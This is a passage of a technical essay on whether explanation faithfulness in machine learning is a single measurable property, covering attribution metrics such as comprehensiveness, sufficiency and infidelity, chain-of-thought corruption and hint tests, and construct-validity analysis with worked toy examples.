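# Whether Explanation Faithfulness Is a Single Measurable Property

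## What faithfulness metrics compute, and what it means to measure one thing

Neural networks and other machine-learning models don't give reasons for their outputs, so researchers have developed methods for explaining those outputs. A *feature attribution* gives every feature of the input (each word, pixel or table column) an importance score. A *rationale* identifies a subset of the features as important, without scoring them. Language models can also write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning before the answer. Any of these explanations is *faithful* if it accurately represents what the model did.

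Faithfulness matters whenever someone acts on an explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions a clinician who wants to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and American lenders, who must by law tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons. Researchers have proposed dozens of metrics for faithfulness, and their scores often conflict. The metrics may all measure one property with error, or they may measure several properties that share a name. Faithfulness might also be a single requirement that stays incomplete until someone decides what the explanation is for, or the metrics might be measuring something other than faithfulness.

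Two faithfulness metrics can disagree about which explanation of a single prediction is best. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) trained a neural network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then applied four attribution methods to its prediction for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". One of the four was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around the input and uses the coefficients as importance scores. They scored the four explanations with two metrics. Sufficiency measures how much confidence the network loses when given only the explanation's top-ranked words. Decision flip measures what fraction of the sentence one has to delete, most important words first, before the prediction changes. LIME's explanation ranked last on sufficiency and first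 on decision flip, while the explanation from another method, which omits one word at a time and records the drop in confidence, ranked first on sufficiency and last on decision flip.

Both results may have been calculated correctly. Suppose a model labels a review positive only when two words are both present. Deleting either word changes the label, so an explanation that ranks one of them first does well on decision flip. But that word alone is not enough for a positive label, so the same explanation does badly on sufficiency if the test keeps only one word. The two scores do not show whether the network in the experiment worked this way.

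### Faithful and plausible

Two slightly different definitions of faithfulness are in common use. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Shanklin and colleagues refer instead to the model's behaviour for a particular input. In principle, two models could behave identically, giving the same outputs for the same inputs, but reason differently in between. Jacovi and Goldberg found that part of the literature avoids this problem by assuming, without saying so, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The looser phrase "what the model did" covers both definitions. Some authors call the same property *fidelity* or *correctness*.

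*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Plausible but unfaithful explanations could do real damage in court, where a judge may mistake them for the model's actual grounds for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

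In real data, too, one explanation method can score higher than another on one property and lower on the other. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. On film reviews, attention weights, the numbers by which a network weighs its tokens internally, matched the human markings better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, with random scores at 0.259). But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more than removing those with the highest attention weights (0.187 against 0.129).

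Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of faithfulness testing, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. They also exclude human-supplied correct answers, because an explanation should be faithful whether the prediction is right or wrong. They argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since every explanation simplifies the model and will deviate from it somewhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the same graded view.

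### Five formulas for attributions and rationales

Let $x$ be the input and $s(x)$ the model's score for the output being explained, usually the probability of the class it predicts. The class stays fixed when the input changes. For a rationale $R$, the input without the features in $R$ is $x^{\setminus R}$, and the input with only those features is $x^{R}$. An attribution gives feature $i$ the importance $\phi_i$.

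DeYoung and colleagues define *comprehensiveness* as

$$\text{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Comprehensiveness is how much confidence the model loses in its prediction when the features identified in the explanation are deleted. A higher value counts as evidence of a more faithful explanation, and a negative value means that the model became more confident after the deletion.

*Sufficiency* has nearly the same form:

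$$\text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^{R}).$$

Sufficiency is the confidence the model loses when its input contains only the features the explanation names. A lower value counts as more faithful, so a high sufficiency score means that the explanation is insufficient.

Both formulas need a set of features, but an attribution supplies only scores. DeYoung and colleagues therefore take the top $k$ tokens, where $k$ is the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. Alternatively, they compute the metric for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and average the results. Later authors have kept the names but changed the details, so two papers can both report "comprehensiveness" and have computed noticeably different quantities. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) masks tokens, uses log probabilities, and stops at the top 5 percent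 on long texts.

The averaging comes from work on images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted an objective score for heatmaps, pictures that colour each pixel by its importance. They use a handwritten 3 as an example. A heatmap that covers the whole digit looks sensible but gives no hint of why the model did not see an 8. A better one picks out the horizontal bar and the missing stroke on the left. People can see the difference, but an automated comparison needs a number. The solution was to destroy the image step by step, in the order that the heatmap gives, and watch the score fall. This produces a *deletion curve*, and its summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, write as

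$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} s(x^{(0)}) - s(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ deletions, $L$ is the number of deletions and the angle brackets average over all images. It is the average drop in the model's score as features disappear in order of claimed importance. If the most important pixels go first, a high value counts as faithful. One can also start with the least important, in which case the score ought to hold up and a low value is better.

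None of these formulas uses the size of the importance scores, only their order. *Faithfulness correlation* uses the sizes. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it as

$$\mu_F = \operatorname*{corr}_{S:\,|S|=n}\left(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\;\; s(x)-s\big(x_{[S=\bar{x}]}\big)\right).$$

Here $x_{[S=\bar{x}]}$ is the input $x$ with the features in the subset $S$ set to a baseline value, such as zero or the mean of the training data. The metric is the correlation, over many subsets of $n$ features, between the total importance an attribution gives to a subset and the drop in score when that subset is set to the baseline. There are usually far too many subsets to try them all, so Bhatt and colleagues sample them at random and warn that this may make the estimate inaccurate.

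*Infidelity*, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaces the correlation with a squared error:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi - \big(s(x)-s(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right].$$

To compute infidelity, the experimenter subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in the model's score that the attribution implies and the actual change, so lower is better. Doubling every importance score would not change faithfulness correlation, but it would generally change infidelity, which also depends on the scale of the importance scores.

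Yeh and colleagues leave the choice of perturbation open, and they prove that this choice largely determines which explanation method scores best. If the perturbation is a tiny change to one feature at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. If the perturbation sets one feature at a time to zero, the best explanation corresponds to occlusion, which blanks out a feature and records the drop in the output. A particular weighting over subsets of features yields Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

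A toy model from Shanklin and colleagues is small enough to check all this by hand. It has four features, each present or absent, and its score is 20 when all four are present. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12 points, feature 2 by 3, feature 3 by 2 and feature 4 by 1. The score is 1 when only features 1 and 2 are present, 7 with only 2 and 3, 6 with only 3 and 4, and 5 with only 1 and 4. With any single feature, it is 0. The table compares three attributions. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale is the top two features. The sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity figures come from Shanklin and colleagues. The last two columns apply the remaining formulas to the same model, using one-feature subsets for the correlation and four deletions for the curve.

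| Importance of features 1, 2, 3, 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Deletion curve (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 1.00 | 13.2 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | −0.10 | 11.6 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 | −0.36 | 12.2 |

The first attribution states the effect of removing each single feature exactly. It comes first on three metrics and last on two. Even comprehensiveness and the deletion curve part ways over it, although both consist in deleting top-ranked features. Comprehensiveness here depends only on what happens once the top two are gone, whereas the curve also gives credit for the 12 points that the first deletion costs. No noise or sampling enters any of these numbers, so random error cannot account for the reversals. (A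 model built for the purpose shows that reversals are possible, of course, and gives no idea how common they are.)

Much of the trouble comes from features that act jointly. Removing feature 3 lowers the score by 2 points and removing feature 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. Jacovi and Goldberg write that tests that erase parts of the input assume the parts contribute independently of each other, though they do not endorse that assumption. When it fails, no list of four numbers can record everything the model does with four features, and each metric rewards a different part of what the list can record.

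Joint action also distorts comparisons between models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) tests every ordering of the features on the same input to find the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency possible for each of four toy models. These limits differ between models, so a comprehensiveness of 0.2 could be nearly perfect for one model and poor for another. The model with the best attainable sufficiency is also not the one with the best attainable comprehensiveness. The paper proposes rescaling the scores so that every model has the same upper and lower limits.

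### Two kinds of test for chains of thought

A chain of thought gives no importance scores, so the formulas above do not apply to it directly. Researchers mostly use one of two procedures instead. In a *corruption test*, they damage the reasoning text and check whether the answer changes. These tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions.

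| Test | What the experimenter does | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the text off before it reaches the answer and asks for an answer at once | The answer changes |
| Adding a mistake | Puts an error into one step and lets the model write the rest | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part, keeps its meaning, and lets the model write the rest | The answer stays the same |
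| Filler | Replaces the whole text with meaningless symbols such as ellipses | The answer changes |

Three of these tests assume that a model did not need its reasoning if it gives the same answer when that reasoning is removed or corrupted. Researchers call such reasoning post-hoc, meaning that the model already had the answer and wrote a justification for it. In the paraphrasing test, an unchanged answer instead counts in favor of faithfulness, because rewording the reasoning should make no difference if its stated meaning leads the model to its answer. Experimenters can simply record whether the answer changed, but Sun and colleagues use a finer scale, the drop in the probability of the original answer, which runs from −1 to 1.

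These tests measure whether the answer depends on the text, and that varies with the difficulty of the question. In the 2023 experiments, which used Anthropic's Claude models according to *Lie to Me* (2026), two tasks, AQuA and LogiQA, scored as the most faithful by some margin. One explanation suggested in the 2023 paper is that the models relied more on written reasoning for these tasks because they could not do them well without it. If that is right, a model could score low on an easy question simply because it did not need to write out its reasoning, even if the text was accurate.

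*Hint tests* change the question without editing the model's reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The experimenter then picks one of the other options at random and asks the question again, preceded by a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" and the chosen letter. The test counts only the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer. In those cases the cue very probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. A chain of thought that argues for the new answer without mentioning the cue fails the test.

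The design is attractive because the experimenter knows one true cause of the answer, having planted it. But the test leaves the rest of the reasoning unexamined. Researchers must also decide what counts as an acknowledgement. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* warns that searching for words can mislead, because a chain of thought may mention the professor even though the remark had no influence on the reasoning. Sun and colleagues left hint tests out of their experiments because the results are sensitive to how one identifies an acknowledgement. The choice of cue also limits what a test covers. *Lie to Me* points out that an earlier study of three reasoning models had tried only hints that encourage a model to agree with the user, on a single benchmark.

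The two procedures could give opposite results on the same text. Suppose the professor's opinion tips a model towards option B. The model writes four sentences of dubious physics in favour of B, then answers B because of them. The text passes the early-answering test because removing those sentences changes the answer, but it fails the hint test because it never mentions the professor.

### Checking a metric without the right answer

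We could test which metric to believe by scoring true and false explanations of a model whose reasons are known, then checking which metric's scores separate the two. For most models, nobody knows those reasons. Tomsett and colleagues write that a real test of validity would need ground-truth importance maps, which are what attribution methods are meant to estimate. They tried to make such maps using images generated by rules, but this was possible only for very simple models, and the results did not carry over to the more complex models they cared about.

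Weaker checks are available. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that any check must be able to refute an explanation, and cites a finding that some methods produce the same output even after the model's weights are randomised. Such methods cannot be describing the model. Chan and colleagues compared real explanations with random importance scores and counted how often each metric scored the real ones higher. They acknowledge assuming that the real ones were very likely more faithful, since they could not guarantee it "when the measurement of faithfulness is still under debate". A metric that fails this comparison is suspect, but one that passes may still be unable to rank two serious explanations correctly.

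Psychologists have the same difficulty with anxiety. They cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from several measures, such as questionnaires, clinicians' ratings and perhaps pulse. A property that has to be inferred in this way is called a *construct*. In their 1955 paper on construct validity, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed how to tell whether a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, apply this idea to metrics for explanations and treat faithfulness as a construct. On this approach, comprehensiveness, infidelity and the other metrics are *operationalizations* of faithfulness, procedures that turn the construct into a number.

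Three ideas from that tradition are useful here. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in a set of scores that is not random error,

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2},$$

where $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the scores that one observes and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance they would have without error. Give an anxiety questionnaire to a hundred people on two Mondays in a row. If little has happened to them in the meantime, and yet the people who scored high the first time are scattered all over the range the second time, then the questionnaire was mostly recording chance. The correlation between the two Mondays estimates the reliability. Li and colleagues take 0.9 as the minimum for an acceptable measure. They also look at consistency across different subsets of the data and, where people do the scoring, at agreement between raters.

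A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. A bathroom scale gives consistent readings, but they don't show who is anxious. *Convergent validity* is evidence that measures of the same construct correlate. For example, people who score high on one anxiety questionnaire should tend to score high on another, and a clinician should tend to rate them as anxious. *Discriminant validity*, which Li and colleagues call divergent validity, is evidence that measures of different constructs correlate less than measures of the same construct do. For an anxiety questionnaire, a depression questionnaire is a harder comparison than a vocabulary test. If the depression questionnaire correlates with it as strongly as other anxiety measures do, both may be measuring general unhappiness, or even just a tendency to tick the high boxes on any form. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 for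 examining both kinds of evidence together, in a table they called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

By this standard, if faithfulness metrics measure one thing, each metric should be reliable, and explanations that score well on one should tend to score well on the others. The metrics should also correlate more with each other than with measures of something else, such as how easy an explanation is to read. Researchers have borrowed the tools because these checks don't require knowing the model's true reasons.

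Faithfulness metrics don't fit the framework of psychological testing perfectly, because it is less obvious what takes the place of the person being tested. Tomsett and colleagues treat the neural network as the person, the attribution methods as a battery of tests and the input images as the raters who administer them, though they concede that the analogy is imperfect. Li and colleagues instead score *concepts*, patterns inside a language model that a method has extracted as explanations, so each concept takes the place of a person. This choice affects the statistics, because the same two metrics can correlate differently across images than across explanations of one image. Tomsett and colleagues also use "internal consistency reliability" for agreement between different metrics, which is convergent validity in Li and colleagues' terms.

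Test-retest reliability is also of little use when a metric is deterministic, because a second run on the same data returns the same score. Most of the metrics that Li and colleagues examined are deterministic, and Tomsett and colleagues set this form of reliability aside for the same reason. It is more informative to check whether such a metric's scores stay consistent when the images or sentences change.

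Convergent evidence also needs care because similar methods can make two metrics correlate. DeYoung and colleagues' averaged comprehensiveness is a deletion curve for text, so close agreement with another deletion curve on the same explanations would not be surprising. Agreement between a deletion curve and infidelity would be stronger evidence, though both still change the input and measure the effect on the score.

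## The view that faithfulness is one property measured with error

On this view, the possible explanations of a model's output have a single ranking from least to most faithful, and each metric estimates an explanation's place in it with some error. A trained network is fixed, so there is a fact about what it did with a given input, and an explanation can be closer to or further from that fact. Similarly, thermometer readings from the mouth, ear and forehead often differ by a few tenths of a degree, but the patient has only one body temperature. Shanklin and colleagues, who reject this view for faithfulness, say it treats the metrics as indicators of one fixed quantity, each with its own errors.

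### Noise lowers correlations

Two metrics can correlate weakly even if they measure exactly the same thing. Suppose each observed score is a true score plus random error, $X = T_X + E_X$ and $Y = T_Y + E_Y$, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. The errors widen the spread of $X$ and $Y$ without adding to their covariance, so the observed correlation comes out smaller than the true one. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how to undo this. His *correction for attenuation* is

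$$r_{T_X T_Y} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_X \cdot \text{rel}_Y}},$$

where $r_{XY}$ is the observed correlation and $\text{rel}_X$ and $\text{rel}_Y$ are the two reliabilities. If two metrics correlate at 0.50 and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the true correlation is $0.50/\sqrt{0.42}$, or about 0.77. A correlation that looked mediocre now looks fairly strong.

The corrected correlation is still below 1. With those reliabilities, two measures of a single property should correlate at about 0.65, so unreliability doesn't fully account for the observed 0.50. But if both reliabilities were really 0.5, the same observed correlation would correct to exactly 1. Anyone who treats low correlations between metrics as proof of several properties therefore needs good estimates of reliability first.

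The correction can't account for every disagreement between metrics. It divides by a positive number, so it never turns a negative correlation into a positive one. It also assumes that the metrics' errors are unrelated. Two metrics that both delete words may make errors on the same sentences, which raises their observed correlation, and the correction then inflates it further. Finally, the correction removes only random error. A metric that makes the same mistake every time can have a reliability close to 1, so the correction changes almost nothing.

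That last limit is a problem because much of the known error in faithfulness metrics is systematic. Deleting four of the more informative words from Chan and colleagues' example review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", might leave "A story that the well". The network's confidence then depends partly on the missing words and partly on how it handles a string unlike anything in its training data. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) think it unlikely that a model reasons about such a fragment as it did about the full sentence. Repeating the deletion doesn't remove this error, because it gives the same misleading number each time.

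Deletion can also give away the answer. *Evaluation by restoring pixels* starts from an empty image, adds back the pixels an explanation ranks highest, and checks how quickly accuracy recovers. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) splits the information behind that accuracy into three terms:

$$I(x'_h; C) = I(C; x'_h \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x'_h).$$

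Here $I$ is mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another), $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask that marks the selected pixels, and $x'_h$ is the image with those pixels kept and the rest filled in. The test is meant to measure the first term, which is the information in the pixels themselves. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask. If an explanation method always picks pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other, the location alone reveals the class, so the method can score well without identifying anything the model used.

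Other errors come from coarse scoring. One metric in Chan and colleagues' comparison measures only whether deleting the single top-ranked word changes the prediction. For recent explanation methods, this happens at most 14 percent of the time, and all the other explanations score zero. Decision flip depends on which class the model favours when it gets no words. If the model predicts the same class for the full sentence, a flip is less likely however good the explanation is.

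These are all faults in the instrument, and a defender of the single ordering can fairly say that researchers should fix them before drawing conclusions from disagreement.

### Scoring metrics against known cases

If some metrics are better instruments than others, it should be possible to rank them. Chan and colleagues proposed *diagnosticity* for this purpose. For a metric $F$ and two explanations $u$ and $v$ of the same output,

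$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v),$$

where $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that $F$ gives $u$ the better score. Diagnosticity is the probability that the metric picks the more faithful explanation of a pair. A metric with no information about faithfulness would score 0.50, provided it never gives both explanations the same score.

They estimated this probability by comparing real explanations with random ones, using 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and network. They also proved that occasional mistakes about which explanation is better have little effect, because the estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$ if the real one is more faithful with probability above $1-\varepsilon$. Comprehensiveness scored highest, averaging 77 percent on BERT, a pretrained language model, and 76 percent on a smaller convolutional network. Sufficiency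 scored 74 and 75 percent. The metric that deletes one word scored 8 and 10 percent, mostly because a tie counts as a failure.

These results are consistent with metrics that measure one property with different amounts of error, but they can't establish that view, because the definition of diagnosticity already assumes a single ordering. The symbol $\succ$ in the condition has no subscript and means "more faithful" independently of any metric. Suppose faithfulness were two unrelated properties, and real explanations usually beat random ones on both. A metric for each property could reach 75 percent diagnosticity while the two metrics ranked the real explanations in opposite orders. Keeping only pairs in which $u$ wins on every reasonable definition would make diagnosticity well defined, but it would exclude the pairs that cause the dispute.

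Zhao and Aletras used diagnosticity to test a remedy for unnatural inputs. They randomly blanked out part of each word's vector, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, instead of deleting whole words. A word with importance 0.8 loses about 80 percent of its vector in their soft version of comprehensiveness and keeps about 80 percent in soft sufficiency. Average diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency.

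This is only tentative evidence of less error. The starting values are far below Chan and colleagues' figures, even on the two datasets that both pairs of experiments share, so diagnosticity depends heavily on the details of the setup. Zhao and Aletras used normalized versions of the metrics that set negative changes to zero, and a different mix of attribution methods. The soft formulas also reward attributions simply for giving large scores. If an attribution gave every word an importance of 1, soft comprehensiveness would blank the whole input and soft sufficiency would leave it intact, so the attribution would get a perfect result on both. Unless the scores are first rescaled to a common total, some of the gain could come from their size.

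### Building the faithful explanation in

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replaced the assumption about random explanations with an intervention on the model. Their framework, Causal Diagnosticity, uses two edited copies of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one copy is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other to treat her as a lawyer, so both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only to the first copy, so a good metric should score it above "she is a lawyer" for that copy.

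They built four tasks this way:

- Fact checking uses questions like the one about Rihanna.
- In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...". One copy can use the relation between a country and its capital, while the other has been told of a different capital and can use only the relation between a country and a city.
- Object counting swaps items between categories. If a countertop becomes a fruit and a grape becomes furniture, the number of fruits in the list stays the same.
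- Multi-hop reasoning changes one fact in a chain of several without changing the final answer.

In the main experiments, each edit was a new fact placed in the prompt with an instruction to use it. Zaman and Srivastava supplied explanations written to match each edit. The table gives the diagnosticity of five metrics for chains of thought. The first four are the corruption tests, scored by the change in the answer's probability. The fifth, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to compare the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation.

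| Metric (Qwen2.5-7B / Gemma-2-9B) | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
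| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric, scoring significantly above 0.50 in five of the eight columns of results, though never by much. No metric did significantly better than chance on multi-hop reasoning. Metrics that return only yes or no scored worst, again because of ties. For example, the filler test scored 0.82 on fact checking, but only 0.008 when it returned just yes or no.

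The low values for Gemma are harder to explain as noise. Random error can lower a metric's diagnosticity to 0.50, but not to 0.27 over a thousand counting questions. Unless many of those pairs tied, the filler test tended to score the unfaithful explanation higher. One possible reason is that the edited fact is in the prompt. A faithful explanation only repeats that fact, so removing the explanation may have little effect on the model's answer, whereas an unfaithful one introduces a competing fact that can change it.

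The labels have problems too. If an edit works, the edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did for fact checking, but it did so less than half the time in the analogy task, so CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 there may mean very little. Scores also depend on the editing method. When Zaman and Srivastava changed the model's weights instead of its prompt, the filler test's score for Qwen on fact checking dropped from 0.82 to 0.46. They report correlations of 0.90 or more between the two editing methods, but metrics that score near zero under both contribute a good deal to that agreement.

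Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, avoided editing by designing tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have computed. They used these tasks to label 3,066 chains of thought from ten models as faithful or unfaithful. Most metrics performed close to chance and did worse on longer chains. The best reached an AUROC of 0.70, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen faithful chain above a randomly chosen unfaithful one 70 percent of the time. A different metric did best on individual steps, with an AUROC of 0.59. Neither metric's performance carried over to the other settings.

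Poor results like these don't refute the single ordering, because very noisy metrics would correlate weakly even if they all measured the same property. Here researchers at least have something to check the metrics against, but only in a narrow set of cases. An explanation that cites a fact the model never had is unfaithful on almost any definition. The experiments don't show how to order two explanations that are both true of the model but describe different things about it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* makes the related point that both benchmarks' labels depend on particular tasks and interventions, with no common ground truth behind them.

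### One explanation for ten metrics

If all metrics track one property, a single explanation should be able to score well on all of them. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to produce such explanations for ten attribution metrics. Four, including faithfulness correlation and a version of infidelity, use the size of the importance scores. The other six use only their order, as deletion curves do.

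Their theorem assumes an attribution that achieves the best possible correlation between the summed importance of a set of features and the effect of removing that set, whichever sets are compared. Such an attribution must rank all sets correctly by the effect of removing them. Its top three features are then the three whose joint removal does the most damage, and the same holds for any other number. The attribution therefore also produces the best deletion curve and is optimal on all ten metrics.

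But the attribution the theorem requires may not exist. In the four-feature toy model described earlier, removing feature 1 lowers the score more than removing feature 3, and removing feature 2 lowers it more than removing feature 4. Any attribution that matches these comparisons must give features 1 and 2 more total importance than features 3 and 4. But removing 1 and 2 together lowers the score by 14, while removing 3 and 4 together lowers it by 19. No list of four numbers can satisfy all these comparisons, so the theorem doesn't apply. Guo and colleagues also rewrote infidelity as a correlation, so it no longer depends on the scale of the scores. Their formula therefore covers all four size-based metrics partly because they changed one of them.

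The training procedure is less unified than the theorem, because it uses the ten metrics to select examples rather than as ten separate terms in the training objective. Guo and colleagues first generated explanations with existing methods, removed near-duplicates, and kept only those that passed a threshold on all ten metrics. They then trained a network to imitate the remaining explanations, and gradually shifted the training towards the correlation objective.

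On each of 12 tasks with images, text and tables, DeepFaith had or tied for the best average rank across the ten metrics. These averages ranged from 1.8 to 4.4, where 1 would mean ranking first on every metric. In the four tasks for which the paper reports individual scores, combining imitation with the correlation objective beat either one alone on all ten metrics, so the metrics do not conflict strongly there. Still, on ImageNet photographs with one of the image models, the trained explainer's faithfulness correlation was only 0.026, far from the ideal attribution in the theorem.

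Even complete success would show only that the metrics are compatible, not that they measure the same property. A stronger test is to train on one metric and check whether metrics not used in training also improve. Sun and colleagues did this for the four corruption tests. Training on one test improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. Both counts exceed the 36 expected by chance, but they are well below what we should see if the four tests measured one property, the training worked and the noise was small.

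### Would better measurement make the metrics agree?

The main objection to the error view is that better measurement should reduce error but will not remove differences of definition. Sampling more subsets makes an estimate of faithfulness correlation more precise, but the estimate still converges on faithfulness correlation, not comprehensiveness. The reversals in the toy model involved no sampling. Shanklin and colleagues argue on these grounds that the metrics define different quantities rather than computing the same quantity with different accuracy.

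*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) makes a similar argument about the order of deletion. Attribution methods can rank differently depending on whether one removes the most or the least important features first. Earlier work treated this as a fault to repair, but the paper considers it inherent because features share information. Suppose an explanation highlights pixels scattered across an object. The object stays visible whether one removes those pixels or their neighbours, so accuracy stays high in both tests. That counts against the explanation in the first test and in its favour in the second, and cleaner deletion would not change this.

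A defender can reply that an exactly computed score can still be an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Two intelligence tests with different questions give two exact totals, yet psychologists treat both as fallible measures of one ability. Comprehensiveness could likewise record exactly what happens when certain words are removed but be only a rough guide to faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues partly concede this, allowing that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, may be matters of measurement in some settings and of definition in others.

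The reply works only if the defender says which improvements should bring the metrics together. Otherwise any disagreement, however stable, could count as error not yet removed. Zhao and Aletras' results offer a small and imperfect test. On a dataset of news articles, the original comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics had nearly equal diagnosticity (0.416 and 0.385). With soft erasure, which was supposed to reduce error in both, comprehensiveness rose to 0.649 and sufficiency fell to 0.294.

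## The view that faithfulness is several properties under one name

Even with perfect measurement, comprehensiveness and sufficiency could give conflicting results if they measure different properties. On this view, "faithfulness" is a word like "fitness". A weightlifter can be fitter than a marathon runner on a test of strength and less fit on a test of stamina, and more precise tests won't settle who is fitter overall. The remedy would be to name and score each property separately.

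### One model, two rankings

One example is a model whose input has three features, a, b and c, all present. The model adds 0.6 to its score if a or b is present (having both adds nothing more) and 0.4 if c is present, so the full input scores 1. If we keep only a, the score falls to 0.6, so the rationale {a} has a sufficiency of 0.4. If we delete only a, the score stays at 1 because b is still present, so comprehensiveness is 0. The table gives both measures for three other rationales.

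| Rationale | Score with only these features | Score without them | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {a, b} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| {a, c} | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

On sufficiency, {a} ranks above {c}, but on comprehensiveness it ranks below. The ranking of {a, b} and {a, c} reverses in the same way. The metrics disagree because they measure different things. Feature a alone is enough for most of the score, but the model can do without it. Removing c always lowers the score by 0.4, but c alone gives a lower score than a alone. Nothing in the example is random, and the model's behavior isn't odd, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

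Shanklin and colleagues have a term for this. They call two metrics $F$ and $F'$ *rank-non-equivalent* if there are a model score $s$, an input $x$ and two explanations $e$ and $e'$ of the same output such that

$$e \succ_F e' \quad\text{and}\quad e' \succ_{F'} e,$$

where $\succ_F$ again stands for a better score on $F$. Both metrics have to be able to score both explanations. With the four-feature model described earlier, they prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent in every pairing.

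For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, a little algebra shows what the conflict depends on. Write $s_0$ for the score when no features are present, and suppose that both metrics remove features in the same way. Then

$$\text{SUFF} + \text{COMP} = \big[s(x) - s_0\big] + \big[s(x) - s(x^{R}) - s(x^{\setminus R}) + s_0\big].$$

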